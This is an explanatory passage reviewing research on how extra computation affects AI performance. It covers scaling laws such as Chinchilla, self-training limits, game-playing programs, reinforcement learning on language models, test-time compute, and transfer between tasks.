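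The theorem depends on giving every conceivable task equal weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that this assumption implies that the training data provide no information about unseen cases. For search programs, Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that, when all the tasks in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds exactly when any shuffling of the scores of a task's possible solutions gives another task in the set. For a landscape, a map with the same heights rearranged at random must be as likely as the original. Real landscapes don't meet this condition because nearby places tend to have similar heights, and Igel and Toussaint consider it unlikely to hold for practical problems.

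Goldblum and colleagues measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. Almost all random data is incompressible, and at most about one random string of bits in 500 has a program even ten bits shorter than itself. The real data sets they examined compress far more than that. To test whether unrelated tasks share this simplicity, the researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, arranged them as images, and used them to train networks designed for images. The networks still favoured the correct answers over random ones. This is good evidence that one learning algorithm can suit very different tasks.

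Goldblum and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about a speed-up, because they trained the image networks on each new kind of data. It therefore concerns the learner, not transfer between tasks. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* adds that showing real tasks are not uniformly random does not, by itself, justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm's inductive biases must also match the structure of those tasks. The No Free Lunch theorems therefore do not rule out improvement on other tasks, but the mathematics does not determine how large it would be, so researchers have had to measure it.

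### Training on one's own output

If outside data is scarce, a faster model could write millions of pages and train on them, and a tenfold speed-up would let it go through ten times as many rounds. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, limits what this can achieve. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and under the theorem, processing data cannot increase the mutual information between that data and something else. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states that no amount of processing can replace having enough relevant data.

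*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the theorem to models that train themselves. Let P be the model's parameters before a round of training, P′ its parameters afterwards, and X the ability it is trying to acquire. If the model generates its training data using only P and random noise that has nothing to do with X, then

I(P′; X) ≤ I(P; X),

where I stands for mutual information. The loop can keep or lose information about X but cannot add any. The result holds for any training method that meets the assumption. It no longer holds once the model receives outside data or something checks its answers against the truth.

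*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) adds that a model trained only to imitate its predecessor is not rewarded for improving on it, because its training loss is lowest when it reproduces the predecessor exactly. Real training uses a limited sample, which makes matters worse in a simple model of the process. If each generation copies the frequencies in N random outputs from the last, it loses on average a fraction 1/N of the remaining diversity, because rare outputs sometimes fail to appear and never return. With N at 1,000, about 63% of the diversity is gone after 1,000 generations. Running the loop ten times faster would cause the same loss of diversity in a tenth of the time. This simple model leaves out most of what happens when engineers train a neural network, and Zenil and colleagues present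 it as a deliberately narrow result.

Zenil and colleagues also study a simple model in which each generation mixes some outside data with its own output. The outside share can shrink towards zero and still correct all of the original error, provided that it does not shrink too quickly. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only a hundredth of the error remains after 99 rounds, but if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of it remains forever. An earlier version of the paper required the share to stay above some fixed minimum, which they now call too strong a requirement.

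The limit assumes that no outside information enters the loop, so it does not cover some of the most successful kinds of self-training. A chess program that plays against itself generates all its own games, but the rules determine who won. A program that writes mathematical proofs can send them to a checker that accepts only valid ones. Zenil and colleagues do not count either as a closed loop, so the limit applies to a model whose work is evaluated only by itself. Chen and colleagues also cite an argument by the AI researcher Tom Schaul that an agent in a closed system could master any ability if it had informative feedback aligned with the goal, broad enough experience and sufficient capacity. A speed-up supplies more experience of the same kind but does not improve the feedback.

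The data processing inequality also doesn't account for the amount of computation required. Suppose a list of 1,024 entries contains a single 1, and a program has to find it. The list contains all 10 bits of information needed to identify the position, but the program has to inspect entries to get them. A calculation by Zenil and colleagues implies that inspecting 100 entries yields 1.1 bits on average and inspecting 1,000 yields 9.9. A tenfold speed-up therefore yields almost nine times as much information here. Once the program has found the 1, more speed yields no further information.

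*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) argues that for this reason the classical theory misses much of what real learners gain from computation. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess using only the rules and games against itself. In principle, the rules already determine the best move in every position, so a reader with unlimited computing power would learn nothing new from AlphaZero's games, while a reader with limited power would learn a great deal. This reasoning does not apply to facts that the available information does not determine, such as how cells age in Kelly's example.

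Even when a known rule fully determines the answer, the benefit of more computation varies. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 black or white cells. They compared three rules, all equally short to write down. With one, the models soon learned to predict the result, so more computation could not help further. With another, they made no progress. With the third, their loss kept falling as computation increased.

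## Experiments that give one algorithm more computation on the task it is trained for

Researchers have measured the effect of extra computation by training the same kind of language model hundreds of times, varying the size of the network and the amount of text while keeping the learning rules nearly constant. Others have done the same with programs that play board games and models that practise mathematics problems.

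### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known measurements come from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. The models learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, the words and word fragments into which a program splits text. The researchers then fitted a formula to the final losses:

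L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is still above zero. The term A/N^α is the extra loss of a network with only N parameters. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from taking a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. These two terms sum to the reducible loss. A/N^α roughly corresponds to Bottou and Bousquet's approximation error, and B/D^β to their estimation and optimisation errors combined.

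Training a network with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the network and the text should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. Earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a network 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. One reason for the difference was that Kaplan's team used the same learning-rate schedule, the plan for how far each step moves the parameters, for runs of every length. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule suited to their length. A longer run therefore gets the full benefit of its extra compute only if engineers adjust the schedule, so even these experiments do not keep the algorithm completely fixed.

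To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

The constants in the original formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the exponents too much. The original constants implied that a model like Chinchilla should have about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had used 20. The corrected formula agrees with the ratio of 20:

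L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, the network term is 0.081 and the text term is 0.075, so the reducible loss is about 0.157 and the total loss is 1.974. The table below shows how the formula's reducible loss changes with more compute, first when the network and text grow together, then when only the network grows and the text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Compute | Reducible loss, network and text both grow | Reducible loss, only the network grows |
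|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 10 times | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| 100 times | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 times | 0.046 | 0.083 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.075 |

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss if there is enough text to train on. The total loss falls by only 0.053, to 1.921, so the model gives the correct next token a probability about 5% higher on average. Each further tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 50 times the compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes roughly 400,000 times.

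With the text fixed, the first tenfold increase in compute is almost as useful, removing 29% of the reducible loss, but later increases help much less. The second removes 18% of the remainder and the third 10%. No amount of compute can remove the last 0.075, which is nearly half of the original reducible loss.

The lower rows are less certain than the upper ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) used the formula to predict large runs from small ones and found that its errors grew as the gap in compute widened. The second column of losses is also uncertain because it assumes that a larger network never does worse on the same text.

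### Training on the same text again

A faster program that runs out of new text can train on the old text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, became known for the rule that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as the same amount of new text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes their formula as replacing the number of tokens with an effective number, which levels off as the text is repeated more. Under this formula, more passes never make the model worse, but in some of the 2023 experiments they did, and the researchers left most of those runs out when they fitted the formula.

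Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied these harmful repetitions in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They argue that text will become scarce, because the compute used for training grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by only 3%. To imitate this on a small scale, they limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. They started with a network of 300 million parameters, compared with the 10 million that Chinchilla's ratio would give for that much text.

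With the usual settings, the loss on new text fell for the first several passes and then rose, so further computation made the network worse at the task it was training on. The network was overfitting, which means it was learning peculiarities of its training text that do not recur elsewhere. Using ten times as many parameters hardly helped, lowering the loss by less than 0.1. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though the researchers chose the best number of passes for each.

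Kim and colleagues then changed the recipe. Weight decay, a standard setting, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so discourages overfitting. They found that the best value for their largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With weight decay, the number of passes and the step size all tuned for each network, the loss fell steadily with size and closely followed

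L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

with N in billions of parameters. A network ten times as large removes about nine-tenths of the loss above 3.43. This is very close to a proportional return, but there was little left to gain. The 300-million-parameter network already had a loss of 3.57, so no increase in size could improve it by more than 0.14.

The researchers lowered this floor by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. They estimated a floor of 3.17 for an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size, compared with 3.75 for the best model under the usual recipe. The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. The estimated floor is extrapolated from other extrapolations, since they trained at most five networks of each of four sizes. However, five networks that they did train, with 1.4 billion parameters each, together matched what the usual recipe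 would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

Running the original recipe on a faster computer would have produced almost none of this improvement. It came from new rules, which abundant compute made practical. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter network write text, then trained a fresh network of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original text. The new network performed clearly better than the first and roughly matched the 3.43 floor, which shows that one round of training had not extracted everything the original text contained. This result is consistent with the limit on closed loops of self-training, because the original text stayed in the mixture.

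Work from 2026 has narrowed the four-pass rule. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) estimates that the rule holds only for networks of around 3 billion parameters trained at about Chinchilla's ratio, and that larger networks, or those with more text per parameter, should be trained for fewer passes. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds to the Chinchilla formula an overfitting penalty that grows with repetition and network size. Strong weight decay reduced this penalty by about 70%.

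Bryant (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, goes further and replaces the formula. In his version, the loss runs from E, the best possible, up to L₀, the loss of a model that has learned nothing:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

T is the number of examples that the program processes, counting repeats, and D is the number of different examples. A faster program can increase T, which shrinks the second part of h, or N, which shrinks the first. But a larger N also increases the third part, overfitting, which only new examples or a smaller network can reduce. Bryant tested the formula on four kinds of network, in tasks involving images, physical simulation and language. It predicted larger runs better than competing formulas in most cases, so the pattern is not limited to language models.

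### Game-playing programs

Programs that learn by playing against themselves can always generate more games to learn from. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of a diamond-shaped board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training and rated them by playing them against one another. Another program can play Hex perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could also measure how far each snapshot was from perfect play.

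Jones looked at the best snapshot for each amount of training compute. Play was no better than random at first, then improved by about 500 rating points with every tenfold increase in compute until it was almost perfect and the gains stopped. The best snapshots came from larger and larger networks. Each network improved for a while and then levelled off, so speeding up a single network's training would have stopped helping sooner.

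Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so a tenfold speed-up extends perfect play by little more than one board size, as complexity theory would suggest.

Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between compute and ratings in Connect Four and Pentago, according to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024). Ratings can mislead when programs play only against similar programs. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros therefore recalculated the ratings, excluding games between two AlphaZero programs and using opponents based on exact solvers. The effect of network size was almost unchanged.

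*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) compares chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and finds that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had expected a gain of 200 from the same increase. But the later programs also used better methods, so the 242-point figure does not isolate the effect of speed.

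Tests that give a single finished program more time are a cleaner comparison. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, a hobbyist's experiment, Stockfish 14 and Komodo Dragon 2.5 played with between one and sixteen seconds. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a 6.3-million-parameter network by self-play for two and a half days, then varied how many searches it made before each move. A search follows one line of play and evaluates the position at its end. The table gives some of these results, and Jones's, in rating points per doubling.

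| Program | What increased | Range | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's Hex networks | Training compute | Between random and perfect play | 150 |
| Braun's network | Searches per move | 100 to 1,000 | 141 |
| Braun's network | Searches per move | 1,000 to 10,000 | 57 |
| Braun's network | Searches per move | 10,000 to 100,000 | 41 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | Thinking time | 1 to 2 seconds | 55 |
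| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | Thinking time | 8 to 16 seconds | 34 |
| Stockfish 14 | Thinking time | 1 to 2 seconds | 37 |
| Stockfish 14 | Thinking time | 8 to 16 seconds | 27 |

The gain from each doubling shrinks in all three chess programs. The evidence is weakest for Stockfish, whose successive gains of 37, 35, 15 and 27 suggest a good deal of chance. In Braun's test, the larger searches also explored several lines at once, which can make a search less accurate and may explain part of the decline. But *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, a larger hobbyist test with more than 110,000 matches, also found that the gains shrank until the curve was almost flat.

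Without further training, Braun's network rose from 1,658 points with no search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. A speed-up can therefore help a lot when a program is short of time, but the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

His account of the training also describes a speed-up in one component that did not increase the amount of training. He made the program that loads stored positions more than eight times as fast in a benchmark, and it could then deliver them faster than the training program could use them. But he allowed only four uses of each new position, so the training program had to wait whenever self-play had not produced enough.

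### Reinforcement learning on language models

After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a checker scores the answer, and the training program makes successful attempts more likely. Performance is measured as the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100%, so returns must eventually level off, but the experiments show that they often do so much earlier than this limit requires.

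Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on this question. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. They described the share of test problems solved, R, by an S-shaped curve in the compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

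R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the best recipe, B was about 2. At that value, a run with a tenth of C_mid would have made 1% of the possible gain, a run with C_mid 50%, and a run with ten times C_mid 99%. The same tenfold speed-up could therefore multiply the gain by 50, double it, or add almost nothing, depending on how much compute the run had before the speed-up.

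Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run with a single recipe and correctly forecast the next 50,000. When they compared recipes, some changes only made the model approach its ceiling faster. One such change let the processors that generate attempts run without waiting for those that update the parameters. This was close to a pure speed-up, because the model reached nearly the same ceiling with less compute.

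Other changes raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to a higher final score. A much larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) draws the same distinction and includes the quality of the training problems and of the checker among the factors that can move the ceiling. In these runs, extra compute meant repeating the same problems, so the limited set of problems may have partly held the scores down.

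A model's ceiling is hard to estimate before the model reaches it. Khatri and colleagues put their margin of error at 2 percentage points, based on three repeated runs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the S-shaped curve flattens only after very long training, so shorter runs cannot reliably establish the ceiling. It also finds that models that predicted text better before reinforcement learning scored higher after the same amount of it, so one model's ceiling does not apply to its successor.

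Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line, which has no ceiling, on a logarithmic scale of compute. Their theory supports both as approximations over a limited range, and the accuracy of each in predicting later scores varied with the training problems and the test. So when a run's scores still follow a straight line, we can infer little from that about how much further they will rise.

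*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best network size, batch size and learning rate change with the amount of compute, following regular formulas. So training ten times longer with the same settings will usually improve performance less than using the same compute with settings adjusted for it.

### Extra computation when the model is used

A language model can use extra computation on a question by reasoning for longer, searching through partial solutions, or making several attempts and choosing among them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this test-time scaling, as opposed to training-time scaling, and notes that developers now have to divide their budgets between the two.

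Repeated attempts are the easiest to analyse. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, ten attempts give a chance of 9.6%, a hundred give 63%, and a thousand give almost 100%. The first tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the chance of success by nearly ten, but the third multiplies it by only about 1.6. If p is zero, more attempts never help. The calculation also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer, which is easy for a program that must pass given tests and hard for a business plan.

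Computation during training and computation during use can partly replace each other. Jones found that a Hex program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search at each move to play equally well. This substitution works only until the program no longer searches at all. Jones suggests that replacing training with search takes so little computation because search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

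Braun tested the reverse exchange, giving a small network more searches to make up for its less accurate evaluations. The small network had about a thirteenth of the parameters of the larger network used to train it, and it was 291 points weaker when both used 64 searches. Cutting the arithmetic to a thirteenth made the program only about three times as fast, so the small network could complete 186 searches in the time the larger one needed for 64. With 186 searches it was still 166 points weaker, and it needed around 850 to match the larger network's strength at 64.

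A developer who plans to have a model make many attempts at each problem has a reason to prefer a smaller model, since each attempt takes less computation. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that it is then better to train models on more text than the Chinchilla ratio calls for. The best use of a speed-up in training therefore depends on how much computation will be available to the finished model.

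Reinforcement learning can reduce the number of problems a model solves when it is given many attempts. Cheng and colleagues used it to train models on 48,000 mathematics problems. The trained models usually solved more mathematics problems than the originals at the first attempt, but often fewer within 1,024 attempts. In a sample of 240 questions from six tests, one trained model used an average of 2.7 different approaches per question, compared with 3.2 before training. Training had shifted it from approaches that rarely work towards ones that usually do.

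In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used an approach that the original had not used on the same question, so training did more than narrow the choice of approaches. However, the original had made only 16 attempts at each question and might have found these approaches with more.

### Equal gains for equal multiples

Hex ratings best fit the rule that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. In text prediction, each tenfold increase removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute gains shrink. In reinforcement learning, the rule holds only in the middle of the S-shaped curve. The chess programs gain fewer points from later doublings of compute than from earlier ones.

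Hex is also the best case for a proportional return, if strength is measured by the odds of winning. Jones compares his result to a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of the time, or two games for every one lost, so the odds rise in exact proportion to compute. His measured gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute is slightly more than proportional, since it multiplies the odds by about 18. The Hex networks had unlimited practice, every game was scored correctly, and the networks could be made larger, but the gains still ended at perfect play.

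Perfect play is a fixed limit, but the other ceilings depended on the particular recipe, network or collection of text. Two groups had to change something other than speed to improve on theirs. Kim and colleagues lowered their estimated floor from 3.75 to 3.17 with the same 200 million tokens, and Khatri and colleagues raised a ceiling by nine percentage points by using more precise arithmetic.

Returns can also increase before they diminish. In the forum test *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, Stockfish played with very small searches. Going from 200 to 400 positions per move added 111 points, the next doubling added 188, and the one after that added 404. Each later doubling added less, down to 201 points for the step from 25,600 to 51,200 positions.

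## Experiments on whether the gain carries over to other tasks

The experiments so far measured improvement at the task a program was training for. DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how training on one task affects others when each has its own network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues used one learning algorithm for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). They kept the network design and nearly all the settings the same, changing little more than the description of the board and the moves. But they trained a separate network for each game, always starting from random parameters.

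The chess network overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. The shogi network overtook the champion program Elmo in less than two hours, and the Go network overtook AlphaGo Lee, an earlier DeepMind program, after eight hours. However, the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

If the training program had run ten times as fast, a new Go network would have overtaken AlphaGo Lee in 48 minutes and a new chess network Stockfish in 24 minutes, but the existing chess network would have played no better.

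### From ordinary text to program code

A single training run of a language model serves many tasks. Developers first pre-train the model on a large amount of general text. They then often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of text chosen for a particular purpose.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much the first stage helps with the second. They trained networks of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some saw only Python, while others had first been pre-trained on ordinary text. The researchers then estimated how much more Python a network without pre-training would need to reach the same loss as a pre-trained one. When Python was scarce, this quantity, the effective data transferred, closely followed

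D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

Here D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For pre-training on text, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. In one example, a network with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and pre-training helped as much as about 300 million more characters of Python would have.

If a tenfold speed-up went entirely into making the network ten times as large, this formula implies that pre-training would be worth 10^0.38, or about 2.4, times as much Python as before. This gain is well short of proportional but still useful, since collecting ten times as much Python for fine-tuning would raise D_T by a factor of only 1.5. Without pre-training, larger networks stopped improving once the small supply of Python limited them, whereas the pre-trained networks continued to improve with size.

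When Python data was plentiful, pre-training made the smallest networks worse, and they did not catch up with networks trained on Python alone even when given very large amounts of extra Python. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", but did not establish whether better settings would have prevented it or whether it also affects large networks. Python was the only target they tested, so their exponents may not apply to other pairs of tasks.

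*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, which includes a limit on what pre-training can achieve:

L = (G + A/p^α)/f^β + E

Here p is the amount of pre-training, f is the number of fine-tuning examples from the target task, and E is the lowest possible loss. More pre-training shrinks A/p^α towards zero but leaves G unchanged. If G and A were equal, unlimited pre-training would halve the reducible loss for a given number of fine-tuning examples. Reducing it further would require more fine-tuning examples.

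### Lower loss and scores on particular tests

Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer by the loss on Python, but users care more about whether a model's answers are right. Developers test this with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or problems.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmarks from an earlier study that trained models of different sizes. On 18 of them, or 39%, scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On some of the other 28, scores fell, or rose before falling. On others, they jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict or showed no trend.

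Tasks on which larger models do worse seem fairly rare. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding of 12 such tasks among the 204 in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and notes that peculiarities of the tasks often explained the poorer results. In its own experiments, larger models did worse on 7.7% of benchmark problems because their reasoning was too long. Asking for short answers reversed the ranking, so the larger models still had the ability to solve these problems.

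*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found that accuracy sometimes declined with size in all four families of image-and-text models it examined. In the largest decline, a model with 4 billion parameters beat one with 30 billion by 24 percentage points on a jigsaw test. But the researchers used the same results to pick out the declines and to test them, so some are probably due to chance. In 87% of the cases, accuracy went both up and down as size increased, rather than falling consistently.

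The share of tasks that improve in sudden jumps is harder to state because it depends on how the tasks are scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that many jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model must write a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of fully correct answers appears to jump, going from 0.6% to 2.8%, 11% and 35%.

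All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic and phonetic transcription on which scores jumped even when partly correct answers earned credit. Someone who needs every digit of an answer to be right will care about the jump whatever its cause.

Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared two studies that used several of the same benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in the other, which offered more answer choices. On another benchmark, one study showed no trend because its models' losses were too similar to reveal one. The 39% figure therefore applies to one set of experiments, and better testing might raise it.

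Ability on other tasks is also easier to predict after a speed-up because the training text can stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss is a good guide to ability when the pre-training data do not change, even across models of different sizes and designs. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, which tested models with up to 600 million parameters, scores on each benchmark followed a single curve, improving consistently as loss fell. Comparisons are much less reliable when the training text changes. Lourie and colleagues found that either of two text collections could look better for the same benchmark, depending on the text used to measure loss.

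Pre-training loss does not always predict performance on other tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with identical pre-training loss that differed substantially on other tasks. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that more data and larger networks steadily lowered the loss, but that the loss did not predict results on some chemistry tasks. This may be partly because the loss is an average. A model could lower its average by predicting news articles better without improving at chemistry. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises forecasts that rely on this average alone and uses the losses on individual tokens instead.

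Even when better prediction reliably raises scores, the gains are not proportional. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law in training compute when the ratio of text to parameters stays fixed. If each tenfold increase in compute halved −log(accuracy), a model that started at 10% accuracy would reach 32% after one increase, 56% after two and 75% after three. The first increase would multiply the score by 3.2 and the third by 1.3. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best scores models reach after further training level off in a similar way.

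### Reinforcement learning in one field and tests in another

Pre-training text covers so many subjects that it is hard to tell which part of it helped with a given task. Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test, because researchers can train a model on problems from one field and test it on another. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter model, using 5,000 problems from one of four fields in each run. The table shows the change in test scores, in percentage points.

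| Training field | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on mathematics improved the other three scores by an average of 7.3 points, less than a third of the gain in mathematics. Mathematics improved almost as much from training on logic as from training on mathematics, but logic and puzzles improved greatly only when the model trained on them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training, so practice in almost any field could help it use what it had learned.

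The model's nine-point gain on GPQA, a science test, could come largely from learning to present answers properly rather than from better reasoning. GPQA offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score 25%. The model started at about 10%, which suggests that many of its early answers were not in a form the checker could read. After training on mathematics, it still scored less than 20%.

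*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model's score rose from 13% to 55% after it learned to imitate worked examples, and then to 65% after reinforcement learning. The original score was low largely because the model did not follow the required answer format, which it learned in the imitation stage. The ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is therefore better evidence of transfer than the full 52-point rise.

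Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, come closest to testing a speed-up, because they kept the algorithm fixed and varied the compute. They trained models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. As compute rose, errors fell steadily on mathematics tests ranging from school problems to competitions, including on problems unlike those in the training set. Scores in programming and science barely improved, and the larger models became worse at a logic puzzle.

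Other experiments found different effects on programming. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised the average puzzle score from 9% to as much as 24% but worsened performance on programming. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), performance on programming and general reasoning stayed level or improved slightly.

The choice of mathematics problems may explain some of the disagreement. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained the same model on either a full range of mathematics problems or mainly hard ones. Training on mainly hard problems gave a higher score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition (21.7% versus 15.8%), but a lower score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks (73.1% versus 82.3%). These were the best scores during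 training. With the hard problems, the programming score collapsed after about 100 training steps, so running the same training faster would have brought the collapse sooner.

Training in a new field can also undo earlier learning. When Yang and colleagues trained a science-trained model further on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. Training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8%.

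### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different benchmarks are hard to compare, so forecasters often convert them into amounts of compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) define the compute-equivalent gain for this purpose in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a new technique raises the score of a model trained with compute C to a level that would otherwise require training with compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

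Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would match the gain from LATS, a program that lets a language model try several approaches to a problem and learn from failed attempts. On a question-answering benchmark, LATS scored 39 points higher than a simpler program. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with roughly a tenth of the compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, a gain of 39 points corresponds to 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the compute. They call this estimate very uncertain because it relies on only two models.

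The gain can vary greatly between benchmarks. Google made its Minerva models by fine-tuning the language model PaLM on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the fine-tuning had the same effect as multiplying the compute by 1,700 on a benchmark of competition mathematics, but by only five on one of school mathematics. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, they estimate a gain equivalent to more than 3,900 times the compute at following instructions, and no gain on many other language tests.

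A high figure on one benchmark usually overstates the general gain. Giving a model a calculator helps only with arithmetic, whereas more pre-training tends to help with many tasks. Researchers also tend to report the benchmarks on which their technique does well. InstructGPT's highest figure came from human ratings of its answers, and it was trained to raise those ratings.

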